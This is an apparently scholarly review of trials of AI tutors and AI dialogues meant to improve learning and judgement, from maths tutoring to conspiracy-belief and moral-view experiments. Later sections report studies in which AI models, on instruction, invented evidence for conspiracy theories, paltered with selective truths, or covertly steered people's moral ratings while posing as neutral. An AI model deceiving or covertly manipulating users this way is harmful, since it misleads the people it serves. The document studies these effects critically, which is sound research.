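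GPT-5, a later OpenAI model than the one the students used, scored the reasoning in each answer. "This strategy will increase sales" gets 1 out of 5 for falsifiability because it doesn't specify any result that would count against it. An answer could get 5 by predicting 30 per cent more purchases within six months and warning that the plan won't work for recent graduates on low salaries. Ruth would reason this way if she decided that her brother means to repay her, but that she will change her mind if he hasn't proposed a date by Christmas.

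The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The last column is the effect of both treatments together minus the sum of their separate effects.

| Outcome | Causal training | ChatGPT | Extra effect of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying when the claim would be wrong | +0.85 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| Explaining why it should work | +0.55 | −0.02 | +0.30 |
| Coherent logic | +0.15 | +0.45 | +0.48 |
| Variety of ideas within an answer | +0.55 | +0.12 | −0.01 |
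| Difference from other students' ideas | +0.47 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Mark for the answer | −0.13 | +1.02 | +0.10 |

Trained students who had ChatGPT open wrote answers as varied as those of trained students without it, and more falsifiable. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that people keep using a skill they have learned when a capable tool is available. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because the students had finished the game only minutes earlier, and the trained groups were reminded just before the task to use the skills they had learned. Some students may also have asked ChatGPT to add conditions under which the plan would fail, and the researchers did not trace how students produced their answers. A harder test would give no reminder and take place some weeks after the game.

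### Why better reasoning earned no better marks

Students with neither ChatGPT nor the training averaged about 2.2 on a five-point scale. Access to ChatGPT raised marks by 0.86 points, and the training lowered them by about 0.1. Each mark was the average of scores from three master's students who didn't know the writer's group. Their detailed guide gave high marks for reaching former students through many channels, and for tactics such as anniversary collections, discounts and easy checkout. It gave no credit for saying when a plan might fail. In a 180-word plan, a sentence about its limits leaves less room for tactics.

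The marks fit this explanation. Among answers that were similar on other measures, those with an extra point for falsifiability were marked 0.11 to 0.16 points lower. Answers whose ideas were one standard deviation further from other students' ideas were marked about 0.3 points lower. Asirvatham and colleagues conclude that organisations that want original thinking have to reward it. But nobody tried out the plans, so the unusual answers may have been worse. The trial's registration, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2025), also lists ratings of novelty, feasibility and quality, which would be a fairer test of unusual ideas than a count of sales tactics.

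The abstract of another version of the paper calls the two treatments together a "net benefit", saying that neither harms any outcome. The training's slightly negative effect on marks makes that doubtful, though the effect may be due to chance. The researchers assigned 13 classes but calculated the margins of error as if there were about 50 separate groups of students, which makes small effects look more certain than they are. The large effects of ChatGPT on marks and of the training on falsifiability would probably still be clear under a stricter calculation.

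OpenAI, which sells ChatGPT, employs two of the paper's authors, employed another during the study, and paid a fourth as a contractor. Its models also scored the students' reasoning and did most of the identifying and comparing of their ideas. GPT-5 may give higher scores to the kind of prose that ChatGPT writes, which would inflate ChatGPT's measured effect on coherent logic. People gave the marks, so those are less open to this objection. The researchers also registered the trial in advance, and they report that ChatGPT alone had no effect on two of the three reasoning skills.

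The students who used ChatGPT were not tested without it afterwards, so their higher marks are assisted scores, like the 80 in the earlier hypothetical trial. Asirvatham and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the students learned anything from the tool. Giving every student a second case a month later, without ChatGPT, would have helped to answer that and also tested whether the effects of the training last longer than an afternoon.

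## Trials of AI tutors in ordinary courses

Most trials of AI tutors take place in schools and universities and measure maths, physics or course grades rather than wisdom. They are still relevant to Ruth's case because they can show whether using a tutor leaves people more able once they stop using it. AI tutors should also be most likely to succeed in subjects with right answers, since their designers can give them the answers.

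### Tutoring before chatbots

In 1984 the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with a personal tutor finished about two standard deviations ahead of pupils in an ordinary class, which would put the average tutored pupil ahead of 98 per cent of the class. In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed the experiments on human tutoring and found an average effect of 0.79 standard deviations, which is large but much smaller than Bloom's. Part of Bloom's gain may have come from requiring tutored pupils to reach a high mark on each unit before moving on.

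VanLehn found that tutoring software did nearly as well as human tutors if it responded to each step of a pupil's working. Such programs had an average effect size of 0.76, compared with 0.31 for programs that only marked the final answer.

Some programs also held conversations. The best known is AutoTutor, which Arthur Graesser and colleagues at the University of Memphis began building in the late 1990s. It might ask whether a car or a heavy truck suffers the greater force in a collision. It compared the student's typed explanation with lists of common misconceptions and of points that a good answer should contain, and gave a hint about whatever was missing. In VanLehn's review, programs with such detailed dialogue had an average effect of only 0.40. The figures come from different experiments, so the dialogue may not have done any harm. But VanLehn concluded that extra conversation adds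 little once a program responds to every step. That is a reason not to expect much from a chatbot just because it converses well.

### Better practice, worse exams

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues tested two chatbots with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. They randomly assigned about fifty maths classes to three ways of practising. One group used textbooks and notes. The second used GPT Base, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give hints instead of answers, plus each problem's solution and teachers' notes on common mistakes. Everyone then took an exam on the same material without help. The four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's maths, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

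During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the GPT Tutor students did about as well as the textbook group, but the GPT Base students scored 17 per cent lower. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". This is dependence in the sense defined earlier, although the students probably missed a chance to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had.

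Students who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice marks but did no better in the exam than students who used a textbook. The tutor's extra instructions prevented the harm.

The exam came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the gap lasted. GPT-4 also got many of the problems wrong in 2023. A current model would solve nearly all of them, so students who copied its answers would get even better practice marks but probably learn just as little.

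### A tutor in place of a physics class

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, got a much better result with 194 physics students at Harvard. Over two weeks, each student took one lesson in class and another at home with PS2 Pal, a tutor built on GPT-4. The lessons covered surface tension and fluid flow, and half the students started in class. The class was a demanding comparison because students solved problems together with teachers on hand instead of listening to a lecture. Tests before and after each lesson showed that the typical student learned more than twice as much with the tutor, usually in less time.

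Every student took both kinds of lesson, so the tutor's better results can't be due to its having keener students. Its designers had written out the solutions in advance and programmed it to reveal one step at a time. But students at home could also work at their own pace, which they can't do in a class. A well-designed printed guide might have given them some of the same advantage, but the trial didn't include one.

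Students took the final test immediately after each lesson, so it measured what they understood that day. KQED points out that the researchers scheduled the home sessions and supervised them over Zoom. It is therefore unclear whether even Harvard students would use the tutor regularly without this scheduling and supervision.

### An AI tutor with a person checking each message

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of an AI tutor in maths lessons at five British secondary schools. Eedi runs an online maths platform, and LearnLM is a Google model trained for teaching. The 165 students were 13 to 15 years old. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform gave either a pre-written hint or a chat with a tutor. For each chat, it chose at random between a human tutor and LearnLM, which was instructed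 to ask Socratic questions until the student found the mistake. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM before the student saw it.

| Students who… | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| got the same question right on a second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| got that or a later question on the topic right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

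Only the last row shows what students could do on a new topic without help. Human tutors beat the written hints by 26 percentage points on the second try but by only 4.5 points on the next unit, so most of their advantage disappeared once the conversation was over.

LearnLM's lead over human tutors in the last row is 5.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.4 points behind to 12.4 points ahead. The LearnLM team puts the probability that LearnLM was better at 93.6 per cent, which is promising but leaves a fair chance that it was no better. Its lead over the written hints is much more certain. The next unit came soon afterwards and built on the one before, so the trial tested only whether learning carried over to closely related material a short time later. Google also had an obvious interest in a good result.

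The human tutors approved 76.4 per cent of LearnLM's messages with at most a character or two changed, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. They most often stepped in to adjust the pace, because LearnLM kept asking questions after students had run out of patience. One tutor described a child who had the right answer and just wanted to go, while LearnLM continued to probe. The trial had no group that talked to LearnLM unchecked, so it can't show how well the model would have done unsupervised, as Ruth's tutor would be.

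### Why the Maryland result is hard to believe

In all three of these trials, adults made sure that students used the AI. The University of Maryland tested what happens when students can choose whether to use it. Its provost, Jennifer King Rice, wanted evidence before the university offered its own AI assistant to all its students. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, describes the trial, which ran in autumn 2025 with 30 instructors and 2,379 undergraduates. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose which of them would have the assistant in their classes. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and drew on materials that each instructor selected.

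Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections where students had access to the assistant than in other sections of the same course. That would put the average student with access behind about 64 per cent of those without it. Recorded participation in online activities, such as quizzes, discussions and assignments, was 0.90 standard deviations lower. The loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

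The grade result is weaker across all the courses, a drop of 0.29 that is significant at the 10 per cent level but not at the usual 5 per cent. The newest version adds this estimate, which is missing from the abstract of an October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. That abstract gives only the 0.37 for grades.

Of the requests students made to the assistant, 73.8 per cent were for information, explanations or solutions, 11.3 per cent were for practice or help preparing for tests, and 0.7 per cent were for feedback on their own work. Students hardly ever used the assistant to test their own reasoning, which is what Ruth would need a tutor for. These figures don't show that they were avoiding effort, since asking for an explanation can be a good way to learn.

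Brendan Bartanen, an education professor, argues in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (October 2026) that the main claims don't hold up. Only about 15 per cent of students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40 per cent of those used it for a single session. In most courses, students hardly used it. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it, so the trial barely tested tutoring.

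Simple arithmetic supports him. If the share of students using the assistant was also 15 per cent in the matched sections, and only those students were harmed, their grades would have had to fall by an average of 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 standard deviations. A few sessions with a chatbot can't plausibly cause a drop that large, which would put an average student below 99 per cent of the class.

So if access really lowered grades, it must have affected students who never opened the assistant. An official AI tool might have made students feel freer to use ChatGPT for coursework, or led instructors to teach differently. Liu and colleagues say readers should take account of the other AI tools available to students. Such effects would not show that using the assistant makes anyone worse at a subject.

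The two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance. Fifteen instructors had the assistant and fifteen didn't, and some instructors mark harder or set fewer online quizzes than others. If the grades of students with the same instructor have a correlation of 0.2, the 2,379 students provide about as much information as 140 independent ones. Comparing sections of the same course reduces the differences between courses but leaves fewer instructors to average over.

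The low use is the most secure finding. Rice told Inside Higher Ed that the study produced no clear findings, and the university has put the wider launch on hold (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university deserves credit for testing its own product and publishing an unwelcome result.

### Most students leave the tutor alone

Long before chatbots, few students used educational software as much as its makers recommended. Researchers call this the "five-percent problem", after the rule of thumb that only about 5 per cent of students do. AI hasn't clearly changed this.

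*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils in daily remedial maths sessions used the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, set to coach them rather than give answers. Their scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what earlier studies found for Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil messaged it in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The tutor was already one click away, so better access would not have helped.

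Younger children used AI even less in two trials of a reading tutor. About 350 elementary pupils were supposed to log on for at least two half-hour sessions a week, according to the SCALE Initiative's *Study: Giving Kids Access to AI Tutors Doesn't Mean They'll Use Them*. Many never did. Stanford researchers tested whether a human tutor could motivate the children to use the program more. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* reports that this added only one to four minutes of use a week.

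A maths program called Goblins seems to have done better. About 6,000 middle-school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to it in 2025–26. They could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher, in several languages. The half who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the state maths test than similar pupils who used Goblins less or not at all. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares this study with the Maryland trial because Jing Liu led both and wanted to release them together.

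The Arizona study wasn't randomised, so the pupils who solved two problems a week may simply have cared more about maths. Use was also light, and only 6 per cent of pupils spent half an hour a week on the tutor. The result is easier to believe than Maryland's because it is small and unsurprising, but the study's design is weaker. Until someone runs a randomised trial, the study is better evidence that pupils will use a tutor like this than that they learn from it.

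These trials show why researchers have to report the effect of offering a tutor separately from the effect of using it. Suppose regular use would improve someone's judgement by 0.3 standard deviations, but only one person in six uses the tutor regularly. The average effect of offering it is then 0.05, and a trial would need 6,400 people in each group to detect that reliably, according to the formula given earlier. Comparing the regular users with everyone else would show a larger difference, but it would raise the problem with Goblins again.

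### Designs that seem to help

The NUMI trial made pupils want the AI's help by not letting them skip past their mistakes. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (*Making AI Tutoring Productive*, 2026) gave more than 6,000 middle-school pupils the same maths software, with or without an AI tutor. Some pupils also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. With the AI, pupils recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts but spent longer on each question.

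A week later, among pupils who had to get three answers right in a row, those with the AI scored about three percentage points higher on the first type of question they had practised, but this is only weak evidence of a real effect. The two groups did about equally well on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised. The three-in-a-row rule alone made pupils practise more but didn't clearly improve their later scores.

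Other researchers have changed what students practise. In a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei, about 800 students used the same AI tutor, which didn't give answers directly. Half of them got problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the rest, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem from the student's code and conversations with the tutor. Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung and Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton that these students scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in the final exam. Since everyone had the same tutor, the gain came from the choice of problems and not from better explanations. A tutor for judgement could similarly start with a stranger's quarrel, which most people reason about more wisely than their own, and move to the user's own quarrels when the user seemed ready.

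The Taipei team says that an effect of 0.15 may correspond to six to nine months of extra learning. The organisation that commissioned the Goblins study equated 0.11 with three months, and in the English philosophy trial, 0.12 was reported as two months. Pupils' ages and the conversion methods differ, but the comparison shows that "months of progress" can mean little.

Telling students how to use a tutor may help as well. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) gave econometrics students in Chile a version of ChatGPT loaded with their course materials. Before the midterm, he sent a third of the students messages urging them to use it. More of them did, but their marks didn't improve. Before the final exam, he sent a newly selected half of the class three emails explaining how to use it as a tutor: work step by step, ask for practice questions and check its answers. They scored 0.21 standard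 deviations higher than the others. The gain came from questions that required written reasoning, while multiple-choice marks didn't change.

This result needs the same check as Maryland's. The emails increased tutor-style use by only 10 percentage points. If all the benefit went to the students who switched to that use, they gained about two standard deviations each, which is more than almost any teaching achieves. The emails may also have helped students who already used ChatGPT that way, or led others to study differently without any AI. But the trial had only 289 students, and effects detected in trials that small tend to be overestimated.

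Practising with other people looks promising, though the evidence is thin. Babaei-Balderlou and Shakya, in *We designed an AI tutor that helps college students reason*, tested Macro Buddy, a tutor that asks students questions, in four sections of a macroeconomics course at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse. One section studied alone, one in groups, one alone with Macro Buddy, and one in groups with Macro Buddy. The section that used Macro Buddy in groups had the highest average on the third exam, which students took without AI or notes. The section that used it without group work also averaged higher than the section that studied alone without it.

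The course had 140 students, but each method had only one section. The most successful section could have gotten the same result because it met at a better time of day or had a few strong students whom others copied. Still, explaining an idea to classmates makes students produce their own reasoning, which is the part of the work an AI can most easily take over. Ruth could do the same by explaining her plan to a friend after a session with the tutor, without looking at the chat.

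Teachers may matter more than the tutor's instructions. With Goblins, teachers decided which problems to set and for whom, while at Maryland it was mostly up to students to use the assistant. Eedi says on its blog that one trial of its platform succeeded, while another found a smaller effect that could have been chance. In the successful trial, teachers used the homework results in their next lesson, whereas in the other only a third of teachers used the platform in class. This is the company's own explanation for a disappointing result, and the schools probably differed in other ways. But philosophy lessons had the same problem in English schools, many of which never taught them properly.

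A better model might matter less than any of this. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that pooled earlier studies, found no significant difference between those that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used the more capable ChatGPT-4. Both models are now old. Today's models may well be more patient and accurate teachers, but they could also do more of the work that students are meant to do.

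### From school subjects to judgement

A tutor that makes students better at maths may not make them better at anything else. The NUMI pupils showed no gain on another maths topic after a week, and LearnLM's pupils only moved on to the next unit of the same course. Deciding whether to confront a brother is much further from what either group studied. Critical-thinking courses also raise scores in the subject taught far more than scores on general tests.

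The tutors that did well, PS2 Pal, GPT Tutor and LearnLM, also had the correct solution or an explanation of the student's mistake, so they could lead the student in the right direction. Nobody can give Ruth's tutor the correct answer to her problem. Its questions might lead her to abandon a sound decision, and she would have no exam the next day to reveal the mistake.

The harm from being given answers probably carries over more easily, because it doesn't depend on an answer key. Someone who asks a chatbot how to handle every quarrel skips practice, just as the students with GPT Base did. The harm might be smaller, since Ruth could learn from reading a thoughtful reply and, unlike a student who copies an equation, would have to live with the results of following it.

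The habit most likely to carry over outside the course is asking better questions. *SocraticAI* (Sunil and Thakkar, 2025) describes a programming tutor that accepts only eight queries a day and won't help until students have described what they understand and what they have tried. Over three weeks at Ashoka University in India, students went from complaints such as "My code doesn't work" to precise questions about which part was failing and why. One said that the system was "training me to ask better questions". But the tutor refused vague questions, so students had to ask precise ones to get any help. Sunil and Thakkar had no comparison group and didn't test whether students asked better questions without the tutor. They could have asked the students to list what they would want to know before accepting a job or lending money to a relative.

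## Experiments with AI dialogues meant to improve judgement

Some researchers have used AI to try to improve judgement directly, through conversations about being wrong, contested beliefs, and moral questions. Most conversations last a few minutes, and most participants are adults who signed up online, so the experiments are much easier to run than a school trial. They are also the closest anyone has come to testing what might happen if Ruth talked to a questioning tutor. Several show that a short conversation can change what people believe, or what they say about themselves, but it is harder to show that people reason better afterwards.

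### Twelve minutes on intellectual humility

Mahjabin and Baten randomly assigned 400 American adults to one of two conversations with GPT-4.1. In the first, the AI taught intellectual humility in three four-minute stages. People began by recalling what the term means and explaining it in their own words. Next they applied it to situations the AI gave them and analysed their own answers, for example by separating facts from opinions. Finally, they invented or remembered situations in which humility helped or a lack of it caused trouble, and explained why.

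This order follows a well-known scheme for planning lessons by Benjamin Bloom, who also measured the effects of personal tutors. The scheme runs from remembering an idea to creating something with it. Each of the AI's replies was 20 to 40 words long and included one open question that built on the person's last answer. Its instructions also told it to be friendly and accepting, on the grounds that people show more humility when they feel understood.

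All participants, including the control group, which had unrelated chats, filled in the six-statement humility questionnaire before the conversation, immediately after it and 14 days later.

Scores rose by 0.26 points on the seven-point scale among people who had discussed humility and by 0.07 among the others, so the lesson added about 0.19 points. That is roughly equal to each person raising one of their six answers by one step, such as from "agree" to "strongly agree". Two weeks later the difference was still 0.19.

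Mahjabin and Baten report an effect size of 0.46, which would be close to a medium effect. But they divided the gain by the spread of people's *changes*, which is narrow because most people hardly changed. Dividing by the spread of the scores themselves, as in the definition given earlier, gives about 0.25.

The gain was also uneven. The researchers counted someone as reliably improved only if their score rose by about 0.78 points or more, too much to be explained by measurement error. In the humility group 14.5 per cent improved this much, compared with 4.5 per cent of the control group, so the lesson produced a clear improvement in about one person in ten. Mahjabin and Baten found no sign that the effect depended on people's politics or personality.

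### What the humility score leaves open

The last stage of the lesson probably strengthened the demand effects described earlier. People had just spent four minutes arguing for humility, so giving a low rating would have meant contradicting their own examples.

Mahjabin and Baten mention two earlier attempts to teach humility, a five-week philosophy course and a week-long philosophy summer camp, neither of which clearly raised students' scores. Twelve minutes of focused conversation may teach humility better than a course that covers many other things. But it is also easier to raise a score right after a lesson on what the questionnaire covers.

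The researchers defend the questionnaire on the grounds that people who score high on such measures also tend to look for more information and evaluate arguments better. But those people hadn't been coached, so the pattern doesn't show that coaching people to score higher would also improve how they seek information or evaluate arguments. And in the filmed debates that Hanel and colleagues studied, scores on humility questionnaires didn't predict how people behaved.

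The two researchers also note that some people changed a lot and others hardly at all. They take this as a sign that the conversation engaged people's thinking rather than raising every score by the same amount. But people also differ in how readily they take a hint, which would produce the same pattern.

They accept that nobody knows whether the gain lasts beyond two weeks, and that they can't tell whether the stages or the questions produced it. They suggest next testing whether the gain carries over to conversations with more at stake. It is easy to admit self-doubt to an AI. Ruth might tell a chatbot that she could be wrong about her brother, and still find it very hard to tell him.

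Researchers can measure behaviour by looking at what people write when they disagree. *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026) describes a trial in which people comment on political posts. In one group, an AI classifies each comment before it appears and prompts the writer to think about how to make it humbler, while the other group's comments appear as written. Because the prompt comes just before people post, a good result would show only how they behave when reminded.

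### Group discussions with an AI

An AI can also let people talk to each other and supply arguments they have overlooked. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, tested this in two preregistered trials with 1,786 and 2,611 people in Britain. Groups of four or five discussed online for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot compared the conversation with a list of arguments the researchers had collected from 66 experts. It picked one that nobody had raised and asked, "Have you considered…?", with a one-line explanation and no request for a reply.

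In the first trial, groups with the bot raised 16.2 different arguments on average, not counting the bot's own messages, while groups without it raised 14.7. In the second trial, groups with the bot averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers labelled it, while groups without it averaged 15.4. The bot did best with the label "Moderator", and telling people that it was an AI made no clear difference.

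The bot supplied three arguments and groups gained at most two, so people may just have adopted its suggestions. Vuk and colleagues think the bot may also have prompted new ideas. In one group, for example, it mentioned that AI can spot rare symptoms, and a few messages later people were debating whether nurses would lose their jobs.

Two other hoped-for benefits did not appear. Quiet members did not contribute a larger share of the comments than before, and in the second trial, people in most of the groups with the bot felt that the discussion represented views less well, by up to 0.19 standard deviations. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments didn't always fit what people were discussing, and that a list of mainstream ideas may have made people with unusual opinions feel left out. A tutor that worked through a checklist of questions could annoy Ruth in the same way.

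A supportive AI may help people more than one that takes the opposite side. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) compares moral discussions in all-human groups with discussions that included an AI teammate. People scored 0.86 for backing up their claims with reasons or qualifications when the AI was supportive, 0.77 when it took the opposite side, and 0.76 in the all-human groups. This is a useful warning to designers who assume that people think harder when challenged, but a weak one, because the differences between the three kinds of group only just reached statistical significance.

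Both experiments scored participants while they had the AI's help, so neither shows whether participants would think of more arguments, or give better reasons, in a discussion a week later without the AI.

In *Search or Chat?* (2026), nearly 200 people explored a debated topic with either an ordinary chatbot or a search engine, then justified their opinions in writing. Their critical reasoning scored 2.82 on average after the chatbot and 2.85 after the search engine. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect smaller than 0.4, and the chatbot was a source of information, not a tutor. Still, the study gives no sign that discussing a subject with an AI makes people reason about it better than looking it up does.

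### Changing minds with evidence

Researchers know much more about how AI can get people to give up a particular false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence. Belief fell by about 20 per cent and was still lower two months later. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues have since reported that the method also works on antisemitic theories, which are among the oldest conspiracy theories.

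Many psychologists had doubted that evidence could do this, because they thought people hold such beliefs for comfort or to belong to a group. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversations at a time to find out what makes them work. In their first experiment, with 1,290 people, the standard conversation lowered belief from 80.5 to 69.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. It worked about as well when people knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented it as a debate, and when the AI's replies were half as long.

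The dialogues worked much less well when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument. Belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI instead used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. The other features may still matter a little, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the full effect.

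In the second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, belief in the theory fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about it and by 1.4 points after a chat about something unrelated. A third group read a single message the AI wrote in reply to their own account of the theory. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, and Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79 per cent of the effect of the whole conversation.

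This is encouraging, since many people do respond to evidence that addresses their own reasons for believing something. The dialogues are less promising as a way to train judgement. If one message produces most of the effect, people are probably gaining information but getting little practice in reasoning. Suppose the AI told Ruth that her brother's in-laws had paid for the beach holiday. She would rightly think better of him at once, but she would be no better at interpreting the next set of photos.

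The researchers also measured whether people became more open-minded in general. About 12 days after the first of the 2024 experiments, participants rated statements such as one that puts your beliefs above the evidence against them. People who had heard the case against their conspiracy theory differed from the control group by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The conversation changed their minds about one subject, often by a lot, but by their own account it doesn't seem to have made them readier to change their minds about others.

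### The same conversation in reverse

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. Fact-checks rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The AI had permission to lie in every experiment except the one with an accuracy rule. The table shows the average change in belief, in points on the same scale from 0 to 100.

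| AI model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually refused to promote the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points even among people it was supposed to convince.

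One participant was 49 per cent sure that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99 per cent after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then dropped to 10 per cent after a second conversation corrected the falsehoods. In the first experiment, people said the AI that promoted their theory made stronger arguments and was more collaborative than the AI that rebutted it. It may have seemed more collaborative because it agreed with something they half believed.

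People did resist false claims somewhat. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of those who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. People were also more careful in public than in private. After hearing the case against a theory, the share who would post in favour of it on social media fell by 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok argued for it, the share rose by only about nine points, which could be due to chance. People may examine a claim harder when their reputation depends on it.

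Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its power to mislead by roughly two thirds, partly because it then wouldn't argue for the theory in 15 per cent of conversations. This protects users but doesn't improve their own judgement, so they lose the protection if they switch to a model without this restriction.

An accuracy rule also can't stop an AI from choosing true statements that all support the same conclusion, which Costello and colleagues call "paltering". A tutor could say nothing false and still ask Ruth about every message her brother was slow to answer, but never about the winter when his business nearly closed.

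### Chats that move moral views

Moral opinions are harder to check than conspiracy theories, and short conversations can change them too. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who is bad at the job. After each rating, the person talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the act again. Four of the conversations were about the act, and the other four were about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

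The instructions for the moral conversations described the chatbot as an empathetic ethics coach "with neutral position". They also told it to use questions and comparisons to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above 5, and never to reveal that it was trying to change them. To make people stricter, it was to bring up foreseeable harm or alternatives that the wrongdoer had ignored. To make them more lenient, it was to bring up the pressure on the wrongdoer or whether anyone could undo the damage.

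The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average, and the high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.0. Two weeks later the averages had moved slightly further, to 4.7 and 6.8. People's views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed less, and not consistently.

The lasting effect is less certain than the paper's title suggests. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something again, and this chatbot always pushed ratings in that direction. Teng and colleagues checked for this drift using control acts that had started with similarly high or low ratings. Immediately after the conversations, only the ratings of acts that people had discussed with the chatbot had changed, which is good evidence that it had an effect. But over the next two weeks, high ratings of the control acts also fell, while those of the discussed acts stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap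 between them, although the researchers present the result as evidence that the effect lasted.

They also conclude that people didn't notice the steering, because people found the coach and the harmless chatbot equally likeable and convincing. Asking people whether they noticed it would have been more informative.

Some of the changes may have been improvements. Someone who gives the manager an 8, and then thinks about the pressure his family may have put on him, could reasonably settle on a 7. But the coach gave strict people only reasons to be lenient, and lenient people only reasons to be strict, so we can't tell whether participants weighed the reasons or followed the coach. This is uncomfortable for designers of Socratic tutors, because users would have struggled to tell the coach from an honest tutor. It was polite, asked open questions and didn't tell anyone what to think.

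In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) set up two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never deliberately sacrificing an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever would do the most good overall. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them alone again. The researchers used the answers to estimate separately how strongly each person avoided harmful acts and how much weight they gave to consequences.

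Each group moved towards its own chatbot's principles. Immediately after the discussions, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and by 0.98 in their concern for consequences. Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73 but were still substantial. Participants had already discussed every dilemma in the final test, though, so they may have remembered some of their verdicts.

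In a second experiment, 274 Americans worked through the dilemmas and then also said whether they would support 11 policies that neither chatbot had mentioned, such as legalising euthanasia or making organ donation compulsory. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot made people more attached to rules, and that this made them less willing to vote for any of the policies. The other chatbot had no such effect. The estimate assumes that attachment to rules *causes* people to oppose new policies, which the experiment didn't test separately.

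People may also change their minds just because the AI disagrees with them, whatever its arguments. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 younger and older adults in Japan about two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, you can divert it so that it kills one person instead. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. ChatGPT then argued against each person's decision.

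In the two versions, 32 and 37 per cent of people reversed their judgement. Those who had been less confident changed more often. In the footbridge version, older adults with lower scores on cognitive tests also changed more often, which is worrying if people who find it harder to evaluate an argument are also more likely to accept it. But everyone received a counterargument, so some people might have changed their answer just because they were asked again.

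### How to tell better reasoning from persuasion

If someone changes their mind after talking to an AI, they may have reasoned better or may just have gone along with the AI. Researchers can find out which by checking whether people follow good reasons, whichever view those reasons support.

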